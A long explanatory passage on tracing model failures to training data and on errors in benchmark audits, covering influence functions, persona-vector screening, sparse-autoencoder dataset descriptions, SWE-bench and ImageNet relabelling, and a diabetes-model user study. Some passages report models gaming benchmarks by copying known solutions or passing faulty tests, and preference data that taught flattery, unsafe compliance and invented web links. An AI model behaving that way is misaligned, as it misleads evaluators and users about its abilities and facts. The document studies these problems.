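The estimate relies on two quantities from calculus. The gradient of the loss (the model's error on an example) gives, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian describes how fast the gradient itself changes, or how sharply the average training loss curves around the fitted parameters. With n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a query q by roughly

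(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is a gradient and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, derive this by giving z a small extra weight ε, working out how the best parameters shift, and then setting ε to −1/n, which corresponds to removing z. A positive result means that the model would do worse on q without z, so z helped. Some papers use the opposite sign because they consider adding weight to an example.

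The product is large when the same small change to the parameters would strongly affect both examples. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, therefore interpret influence as a measure of how similarly the model treats two examples. They list fixing mislabelled examples as one of its uses.

A very small model shows how the formula works. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for everything, and the training values are 2, 2, 2 and a mistyped 10. The loss on a value y is (θ − y)², so the best fit is the average, 4. To estimate the prediction without the 10, the formula needs three numbers:

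- The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12.
- The Hessian is 2, because the slope of a squared error rises by 2 for each unit of θ.
- The quantity of interest is the prediction θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The estimated change is (1/4) × 1 × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5, which gives a new prediction of 2.5. Retraining on the three remaining values gives 2.

The estimate falls short because the formula takes the effect of slightly reducing the weight of the 10 and extends it in a straight line until the weight is zero. For this model with n examples, the estimated change is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, which is 75% with four examples and 99.9% with a thousand. The error here therefore comes mainly from the tiny dataset.

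### Self-influence and label errors

Self-influence is the estimated effect of removing an example on the model's loss on that same example. For the mistyped 10, it is (1/4) × (−12) × (1/2) × (−12) = 18. For each 2, the gradient is 4 and the self-influence is 2. Removing a correctly labelled example usually changes the loss on it little, because similar examples remain in the training data. A mislabelled example often has no similar examples with the same label, so removing it sharply raises the loss on it. An auditor can therefore rank the training examples by self-influence and check the highest first.

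The loss depends on the recorded label, so a wrong label affects self-influence directly. This is an advantage over feature attributions, which barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues trained a model with the wrong label for an image.

The method works less well when many labels are wrong in the same way. Suppose the true value is 2 but someone mistyped three of the four values as 10. The fit is now 8. Each mistyped 10 has a self-influence of 2 and the one correct value has a self-influence of 18, so an auditor who deleted the top-ranked item would delete the only correct one.

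Wu and colleagues describe how this can happen at a marketing company that predicts which online shoppers will stop buying. The company collects its training data from its customers' websites. If a website adds a step to its checkout, the company's software may fail to record some purchases, and the model learns that similar shoppers are about to stop buying. The records agree with one another, so none stands out.

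The Rain system uses complaints from users, which come from outside the training data. A user who sees a chart of predicted departures can complain that a total should be above, below or equal to some value. Rain then ranks the training records by how far removing each one would move the total in that direction. It deletes the top ten, retrains the model and repeats the process. In experiments with planted label errors, Rain identified systematic errors better from a single complaint about a total than from hundreds of individually marked mistakes. Most of these experiments used simple linear models, for which influence estimates are more reliable than for deep networks.

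### Why the estimates are fragile in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, as it does in the example with four numbers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. In one dimension, the formula divides by the curvature. A curvature close to zero turns a small gradient into a huge estimate, and a negative curvature reverses the estimate's sign. Researchers can adjust the Hessian to avoid these problems, but the adjusted formula estimates something slightly different from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

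The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. For a model with 100 million parameters, it has 10¹⁶ entries and is far too large to store or invert, so researchers use approximations. The simplest, GradSim, leaves out the curvature and compares gradients directly. K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer with much smaller matrices.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one training example might not help much. Retraining a network from a different random starting point can change its outputs more than removing one example would. If a dataset contains 100 copies of the same bad example, removing any one of them has almost no effect, although together they may cause a failure. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise finds that redundant data make attribution less accurate.

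### Attribution in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models. To identify sentences that had taught a model something, they trained one model with and one without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept the queries that only the first model got right. For each query, they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set.

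| Content of the removed sentences | Highest share among the ten most influential |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?", or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public texts | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

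Many of the other influential sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations tested, and GradSim was the weakest.

A plain keyword search did better than all of them on reflexives, where it found only sentences from the removed set. The sentence pairs in that test differ by one word, such as "himself" or "herself", which probably makes the search easy. The keyword search did worse on facts, on "there are" and on words such as "anymore". A developer may still want to try it first, since it needs no access to the model.

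These figures come from comparing each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, influence on the correct answer alone was not enough. A developer who traces a failure this way has to know the right answer, so a wrong label in the test could lead them to the wrong sentences.

Facts were hard to trace partly because it was difficult to remove them from the training data. When the researchers removed sentences with words such as "anymore", the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing sentences about facts lowered accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covers only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models apparently learned many facts from other sentences, or guessed them from related ones. Among the ten sentences that most influenced each fact, 66% mentioned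 only one of the fact's two parts and 19% mentioned both.

The researchers in this study changed the data and retrained the models, but they chose sentences by their content and did not test the effect of deleting the most influential ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in recent studies of language models, influence estimates sometimes only weakly matched the effect of such changes. Different methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

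### Screening data for unwanted traits

Developers often care more about a general trait, such as flattery, than about a single output. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found could not show which training examples were bad. With persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, developers can score each example for such a trait before training begins.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to make one. A language model receives a description of the trait and writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. The model under study responds to prompts under both kinds of instruction. A program records the model's internal activity at one layer and averages it over each set of responses. The persona vector is the difference:

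v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To screen a training example, the program compares the response in the dataset with the response the model would have given by itself. If a(·) is the internal activity for a response, the score is

v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

Suppose the training response measures 3.0 along the flattery vector and the model's own response measures 0.5. Their difference, a score of 2.5, suggests that the example would push the model towards flattery. If the model's own response already measured 2.9, the score would be only 0.1, because the example would change the model's behaviour little. Lambert reports that this screen, called the projection difference, catches examples that ordinary content filters based on language models miss.

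In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the screen on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or arithmetic mistakes. They ranked the examples by how much they expected each to contribute to an "evil" trait, removed those at the top or the bottom of the ranking, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and had a language model score the trait from 0 to 100.

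The study compared four ranking methods. Its own method, Concept Influence, uses the influence formula but replaces the loss on a query with the strength of the trait in the model's internal activity. The projection difference is a rough approximation of Concept Influence that ignores the curvature. The vector filter, a simpler screen, leaves out the model's own response.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
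|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times do not include computing the inverse of the Hessian.

Removing the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score, and training on only those examples raised it. In some cases, the highest-ranked 10–20% produced a more "evil" model than the full dataset did. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and a selected subset gave roughly ten times that. This is direct evidence that the selected examples contributed to the trait.

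Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The fast screens were competitive on medical advice and opinions but unreliable on arithmetic mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A screen that checks examples for evil content may well miss wrong sums, which contain none, even if training on many of them affects the model's character. The slower methods probably did better because they estimate how an example would change the model.

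Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, of which 2–3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may come partly from using less data, since that score tended to rise with the amount of training data. All of the "evil" scores are also very low out of a possible 100.

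### Describing a dataset by its concepts

A persona vector only finds the trait that someone thought to look for. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset needs a broader description, which Jiang and colleagues produce with sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually apply these networks to the model they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues instead run any collection of text through one model, the reader, and use its features to describe the text.

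The method has five steps:

1. The reader, Llama 3.3 70B, processes a document. At each token (a word or part of a word), a program records the activity x at one layer, which is a long list of numbers.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list, a = σ(W₁x + b₁). In this case, the list has 65,536 numbers, one per feature. W₁ and b₁ are learned, and σ is a simple function that typically sets weak values to zero.
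3. A second step reconstructs the original activity as x̂ = W₂a + b₂. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate reconstruction that uses few features at a time. This pressure tends to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.
4. A language model names each feature after reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not.
5. For each document, the program keeps the highest value that each feature reaches at any token.

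The result is a table with one row per document and one column per named feature. A developer can search it for documents with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search by meaning returned a text about corrupted memory, while the feature search returned a text that repeated itself. A developer can also use the table to group documents by a chosen aspect. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the features related to reasoning, solutions to GSM8K problems fell into groups by style of explanation, whereas ordinary methods grouped them by subject, such as money or time.

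To compare two datasets, the program calculates the share of documents in which each feature appears and subtracts one dataset's share from the other's. If a feature for emojis appears in 30% of one dataset and 5% of the other, the difference is 25 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues tested this on datasets with known differences in film genre or tone of voice. They had GPT-5 score how well the top five features matched the known difference, with 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

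They then compared the method with two others in which language models read the texts and proposed differences directly. The autoencoder found larger differences on average, according to a language model that checked each proposal. The other methods required language models to process two to eight times as much text. This gap is largest when many models are compared, because the program can reuse each table, whereas the other methods have to reread the responses for every comparison.

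The same table can reveal misleading correlations. For each pair of features, the program computes

NPMI = ln(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)) / (−ln pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of documents that contain each feature and pᵢⱼ is the share that contains both. The value is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. Two features that each appear in 1% of documents, and together in 0.8%, score 0.91. Many high scores are unsurprising, such as "dog" with "pet", so the program discards pairs whose names have similar meanings.

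Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In a collection of internet comments, the method also linked offensive language to mentions of race, gender and religion.

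This is how they found the link between mathematics problems and "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data. The pairs that stood out joined mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the requests to "hope" in the responses. A language model given the same data missed the link. Jiang and colleagues did not test the link by removing the phrase from the data and retraining Tulu-3. The evidence that the data caused the habit is still strong, because the phrase is so specific and the related Llama model never used it. A vaguer habit, such as a friendly tone, could have many sources, so a correlation in the data would be much weaker evidence.

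The features also limit what the method can find. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, the company that built the autoencoder, had removed many of the harmful ones. A developer using this autoencoder to look for harmful training examples might therefore miss some.

### Changing what a model learns from its data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found faults in the training data and then retrained models, which the Tulu-3 study did not do. They examined Dolci, an open dataset of preference pairs. Each pair has a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen kind of response more likely. The dataset does not record why a response was chosen, so a model can learn from any difference between the two.

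The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Because chosen responses may be longer and therefore activate more features of every kind, they compared the difference within each topic with the difference in the rest of the dataset.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the unchanged data to see whether it would pick up the predicted habits. The predictions closely matched the actual changes in broad features of the responses (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was weaker for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many of these prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data.

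Some of the faults were serious. Dolci contained examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and models trained on it refused fewer harmful requests than before. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement. Other examples encouraged models to flatter people with speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, identify which benchmark a question came from, and include web links in replies on sensitive topics. Nearly all the links the trained model produced were invented.

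Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning such habits:

| Method | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples, or the individual tokens, that show the habit |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the habit, then leave it out when people use the model |
| Activation steering | Push the model's internal activity towards the habit, so that it has less need to learn it |
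| Reward shaping | Subtract a score for the habit from the reward |

In reward shaping, the new reward is r′ = r − λs, where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly a response shows the habit, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose two equally helpful responses get rewards of 2 with emojis and 1 without. If s is 1 for the response with emojis and 0 for the other, setting λ to 1 makes both rewards 1, so emojis no longer raise the reward.

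All four methods involve retraining, but only filtering removes the suspect data, so it is the most direct test of whether those data caused the habit. The other methods can show that a habit is preventable without showing which examples caused it.

The results were best for formatting. The researchers targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and dashes one at a time. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward brought their use back towards the level before preference training, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A filter meant for bold text may detect decorated text in general, so its success does not prove that the bold text alone was the cause. Filters based on the autoencoder's features were more selective, but reduced formatting less overall.

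For safety, reward shaping gave the most consistent results across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in needless refusals. Reward shaping with a larger λ can make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests than the data alone would, while filtering can only stop it from learning a bad habit.

The habits tied to particular prompts were much harder to change. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction case suggests why. After the researchers filtered out the relevant preference pairs, training still made the model somewhat more likely to write fan fiction. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training. The examples they had removed were a plausible cause but evidently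 not the only one, which they learned only by retraining the model.

### Access to the training data

Most people who use or test a model cannot inspect its training data. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language models, lists this as an obstacle to training data attribution in general. This lack of access is a strong objection to proposals that every explanation tool should trace failures to their source. The studies of Tulu-3, Dolci and OpenAssistant were possible because those datasets are public.

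The objection applies to some methods more than others:

| Method | Training data | Access to the model's internals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Needed | Needed | Examples that may have contributed to an output |
| Persona vector screen | Only the new examples | Needed, for the model before training | Examples likely to teach a trait |
| Autoencoder applied to a training set | Needed | Not needed | Contents and correlations of the data |
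| Autoencoder applied to responses | Not needed | Not needed | Differences in behaviour between models |
| Label checks on a test set | Not needed | Not needed | Failures that may be merely apparent |

The autoencoder methods need access to the internals of the reader, but the reader can be a public model unrelated to the one under study. The persona vector screen suits a company that adapts an open model for its own purposes. The company may know nothing about the original training data, but it has the examples it plans to add and can still change them.

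Comparing responses requires only the ability to send prompts to a model. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models, using prompts that included the egg riddle with the missing basket, and found that it pointed out ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often. They also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that offers of personalised follow-up began with GPT-4.1. They had no access to these models' training data, so they could not trace the changes to particular examples.

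In another comparison, they found that LLaVA-Next, a model that accepts images, sometimes added stray words such as "nobody" to its responses. It did this more often than Vicuna-7B, the language model its developers built it from, so the additional training is a plausible cause. An outsider could report the problem and suggest where to look, but only someone with the training data could remove the suspect examples and retrain the model.

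Outsiders are much better placed to diagnose failures that are only apparent, because anyone with the test items and the models' answers can look for faults in the test with methods such as item response theory. Lack of access therefore mainly limits the diagnosis of real failures. It also makes a developer's own account of them hard to verify. If a developer attributes a failure to a few bad training examples, nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis with a different attribution method or check whether the failure disappears after retraining.

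## Errors introduced by auditing and correcting data

An audit of a benchmark can produce a misleading score. The auditor may look only for faults that lower the model's score, or rely on reviewers who make the same mistakes as the model. Some auditors also have a stake in the result.

### Checking only the failures

Suppose a model passes 900 of a test's 1,000 items. An auditor reviews the 100 failures and finds that 30 of them are correct answers marked wrong, which raises the score from 90% to 93%. But 10 of the model's passes are wrong answers that match a wrong answer key. An auditor who also checked the passes would take those points away and report 92%. In general, the corrected score is

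(P + r − u) / N

where P is the number of passes, r the number of correct answers marked wrong, u the number of wrong answers marked right, and N the number of items. Checking only the failures leaves out u, so it can raise a score but never lower it.

Checking only failures can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second model passes 905 items, but 20 of its correct answers were marked wrong and two of its wrong answers were marked right. If the auditor checks only failures, the second model scores 92.5% and trails the first model's 93%. If the auditor corrects both kinds of error, the second model scores 92.3% and leads the first model's 92%.

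Guo measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, the benchmark of images that CLIP could not classify. About half of its images come from ImageNet's validation set, so the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues covers them. By those annotations, 32% of these images have no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 classifiers in two ways. Lenient scoring adds the classes that the annotators found but still accepts the original label. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the annotators found and leaves out images with no ImageNet object. The best model's scores were:

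| Scoring | Images | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

The gain is eight points under lenient scoring, which counts only the errors that became correct. Under strict scoring, the gain is one point and could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.2). Strict scoring made 26% of the model's original errors correct, but it also made 13% of the original successes errors because the class the model named was not in the picture. The model had nearly twice as many successes as errors, so it gained roughly 440 images and lost 400.

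The same problem affects software tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task with an "is not one of" operator. Since 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the operator should return "true", but the hidden test requires "false". An auditor who reviewed only failed solutions could find this fault and give the correct ones credit, but any agent that had passed by implementing the operator incorrectly would keep its point.

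An audit of failures on SWE-bench Verified suggests that scores are too low, while an audit of passes suggests that scores overstate how useful agents are. OpenAI found serious faults in most of the tasks that o3 often failed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports the audit of passes in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that about half of the passing changes would not be accepted. Some of the objections concerned style rather than whether the change worked, so some of the rejected changes still deserved to pass by the benchmark's own standard.

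METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which counts tasks whose tests can reject a correct solution, whether or not an agent submitted one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark, earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

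Medical researchers call a similar practice discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test for an infection with an older one and use a third test only on samples where the two disagree. If both tests are wrong about a sample in the same way, nobody retests it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. It remains in use. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results improved to 95.3% after such retesting. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers changed none of the results because they had retested only the disagreements.

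### Models as judges of labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors increasingly use language models to do it. This is circular if the auditing model makes the same mistakes as the model under test.

Guo compared two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with human annotations. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it.

| Images | Wrong labels according to people | Labels both judges rejected | Share of wrong labels the judges found |
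|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation, random | 11.0% | 7.5% | 47% |
| ImageNet validation, chosen by failure screens | 50.0% | 39.9% | 68% |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | 17% | 40% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 30.5% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 4.0% | 7% |

On ImageNet-A, the judges found only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator had called wrong. An auditor might hope to correct for such misses. If the judges reject a share a of the wrong labels and a share b of the correct ones, and reject a share q of all labels, then the true share of wrong labels is

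p = (q − b) / (a − b)

On the random ImageNet images, a is 0.47 and b is about 0.027. Applying these rates to ImageNet-A gives (0.040 − 0.027) / (0.47 − 0.027), or about 3%, which is still far below the human figure of 10%, so the judges' error rates on one collection of images did not carry over to another. Using rates measured on ImageNet-A itself gives 43%, with a range of 16–70%. On those images a and b are almost equal, so small errors in either one change the estimate greatly.

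The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. On control images with known answers, the annotator missed four of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. Correcting for those misses raises the estimate for ImageNet-A from 10% to 14%.

Model-made corrections can also change a conclusion about models. Guo calculated effective robustness, how much better a model does on a hard test than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. For 22 models trained on images and captions, the average rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points under corrected labels, so they went from worse than expected to better. On the half of ImageNet-Hard with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. The model judges corrected the other half, choosing from classes that an image-and-caption model had helped to suggest. Leaving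 out the three models that made the suggestions hardly changed the overall result, so any bias towards those models explains little of it. Guo suggests another possible reason: the benchmark's failure screen used CLIP, so its wrong labels may lower similar models' scores the most.

There is also good evidence that models find errors people miss. Kisel and colleagues rechecked 2,972 ImageNet images whose original labels they had rejected during re-annotation. For each image, annotators saw the original label, the new labels, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and with the sources hidden. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, annotators accepted its answer or added it to the label in 52.6% of images with one new label and 49.5% of those with several. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on all 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55%.

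Trained annotators had apparently overlooked many valid answers. But no comparison group reviewed the same images without seeing GPT-4o's answers, so the model's influence on the reviewers may explain some of the rise. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk but show annotators the predictions of multimodal language models in a second pass over the full validation set. They think people and models together do better than either alone.

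In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks broken, while OpenAI's agents and a supervising researcher judged 27.4% broken. The engineers' judgements matched the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which were the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. Such tests pass incorrect solutions, so relying on the agents' review alone would have missed some of the faults that inflate scores. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the automated filter had not flagged, so the audit does not show how many faults the filter missed.

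### Suggestions that influence reviewers

Having a person choose the final label does not remove the circularity if they see the model's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled quotations from community discussions by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none. The suggestions did not save time, but annotators often adopted them and most groups felt more confident. Language models scored significantly better against the labels of annotators who saw suggestions than against the labels of those who saw none.

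*The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators. Their labels agreed with a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. A model could therefore score much higher after an audit without giving better answers. Both experiments used tasks that require much interpretation, and the effect may be smaller for questions such as whether a photograph shows a kayak.

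Model judges may be less sensitive to such suggestions. When Guo hid the model-suggested alternatives from the two judges on 150 images, the share of labels they rejected fell only from 38% to 35%.

### Bugs in the audit

An audit also depends on software, and faults in that software may not show in the published numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks. The audit edited test items and checked whether two models' scores changed only when the edit affected the meaning. For two benchmarks, the program that relabelled the answer options changed a field that the scoring program did not read. The models therefore received the same text both times, and a developer might have mistaken their unchanged scores for stability.

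While repairing this problem, Li and colleagues introduced another bug. The new scorer searched for the right answers only among the model's most probable next words and treated any others as impossible, so the measured effect of some edits fell to exactly zero. They noticed this only because they inspected the probabilities behind the scores. This was one small study, so it shows that such bugs occur but not how common they are.

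### Incentives to blame the data

A developer whose model does badly on a test has a reason to look for faults in it. Even real faults can become an excuse for the low score if the developer checks only the items the model got wrong or deletes sound items along with the faulty ones.

In the example with 1,000 items, suppose only 40 have wrong keys, 30 among the failures and 10 among the passes. Deleting all 40 leaves 890 passes out of 960, or 92.7%, a little above the correct score of 92%. If the developer also deletes 20 sound items that the model failed, calling them ambiguous, the score rises to 890 out of 940, or 94.7%, only because the test has become easier.

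Even careful researchers can misjudge the effect of a correction when they delete data. An earlier version of Guo's strict scoring compared the corrected score on 4,767 images with the original score on all 5,464. The corrected score was 2.7 points higher, but about 1.7 of those points came from leaving out 697 images on which the model had done relatively badly. An independent audit found the mistake, and the published comparison uses the same images for both scores.

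The dispute over SWE-bench shows why an auditor's motives matter and why they are hard to judge. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after auditing tasks that its own model had failed, which might look self-serving. But it also reported that every leading model it tested, including its own, could reproduce the original solutions or details of the task descriptions for some tasks, which casts doubt on the models' successes as well as their failures. Critics objected to the replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation.

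Critics can also have a stake in these disputes. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which had just released a competing benchmark, found incorrect verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed. However, The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A party with an interest can still be right, and none of these disputes shows that a developer invented data faults to protect a score.

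An older dispute concerned how auditors had chosen which items to check. TACRED is a collection of sentences labelled with the relation between two names or terms, such as a person and an employer. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) used 49 models to select test sentences that at least half of the models got wrong. Annotators changed 49.9% of these labels. After the corrections, the models' average F1 score, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of actual relations that are found, rose from 62.1 to 70.1.

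Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, objected that Alt and colleagues had used a "small biased sample". They re-annotated the whole dataset and found that 23.9% of the labels were wrong. The earlier percentage was a poor guide to the whole dataset, although Alt and colleagues had said that they selected difficult examples.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested some safeguards against these errors more thoroughly than others.

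| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hide the model's answer from reviewers | Experiments show that visible suggestions change people's labels |
| Include items whose status is already known | Audits have used them to measure reviewers' own errors |
| Check passes as well as failures | Audits have found faults that a check of failures would miss |
| Publish original and corrected scores | Reveals the size of a correction, but its effect on developers is untested |
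| Keep every version of the items and labels | Makes rescoring possible, but its effect on developers is untested |

Blind review can mean hiding the source of an answer or hiding the answer itself. Kisel and colleagues hid the source, as did Alt and colleagues, whose annotators chose from a list that mixed the original label with the models' answers. This keeps reviewers from favouring a source, but the suggestions may still influence them. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the interface said they came from AI. OpenAI used a safer order for SWE-bench Pro, with engineers forming their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, but did not test how much difference this made.

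Including items whose status is already known shows how much of a review's result comes from the reviewers. METR mixed the agents' changes with human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Adjusting for this reduced the average gap between the agents' test scores and the maintainers' verdicts from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points.

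Alt and colleagues reviewed a control group of 427 TACRED test sentences that at least 39 of 49 models had labelled correctly, and changed 8.9% of the labels. This rate does not apply to all such sentences, because the control group included at most 20 for each type of relation. Only 20 of its sentences therefore had the label "no relation", which accounts for about 80% of TACRED.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows that unflagged items can matter more than flagged ones. It examines studies that use a language model to label which cases received a treatment and then estimate the treatment's effect. In one application, correcting the treated cases that the model had missed removed all of the bias in the estimate, while correcting the cases it had wrongly flagged removed none. The paper recommends that auditors sample both flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the outcome.

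The sample of passes has to be large enough to be likely to include an undeserved one. In the example with 10 undeserved passes among 900, a random sample of 100 passes would miss all 10 about 31% of the time, while a sample of 300 would miss them all less than 2% of the time. An auditor can also use a label-error detector to choose additional passes for review, but still needs a random sample to estimate how many passes are undeserved.

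Publishing the scores from before and after a correction helps only if both cover the same items, as Guo's correction shows. When an auditor deletes items, a third score that uses the original labels on the remaining items separates the effect of deletion from the effect of new labels. Keeping the old items, labels and model outputs lets others calculate all three scores and reverse a correction that turns out to be wrong.

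## What users gain, and where data diagnosis should sit

An audit helps only if its findings reach someone who can understand and act on them. Most of the evidence so far is about researchers who were looking for faults. Nurses, loan applicants and busy developers may use a data explanation differently, and a few studies have tested what they gain from one.

### Three dashboards for a diabetes model

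The most direct comparison is *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), which gave 70 nurses, paramedics and other health workers a model that predicts diabetes and asked them to make it more accurate by changing its training data. The model was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it was correct for 80% of the test patients. The data contained eight measurements for each of 768 Pima women and had several known faults. For example, more of the women were healthy than diabetic, and an abnormal number of measurements were zero.

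The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three dashboards:

| Dashboard | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data | The share of extreme values in each column, charts of how the values are distributed, and an overall data quality score |
| Model | The importance of each column according to SHAP, and simple rules that approximate the model's decisions |
| Combined | Everything in the other two |

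Everyone could edit the data in the same two ways. They could drop a column or set limits by hand, for example to exclude patients over 80, or they could pick faults such as outliers from a list and have the program correct them. They had 15 minutes, could retrain the model as often as they liked, and had to finish on the version with the highest accuracy.

With the combined dashboard, 88.8% of participants (16 of 18) improved the model. Their final accuracy was significantly higher than that of people who saw only the data dashboard (p = 0.004) or only the model dashboard (p = 0.001). The data and model groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102). The paper also reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if the two groups' sizes are swapped, so they don't show which of the two dashboards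 was better.

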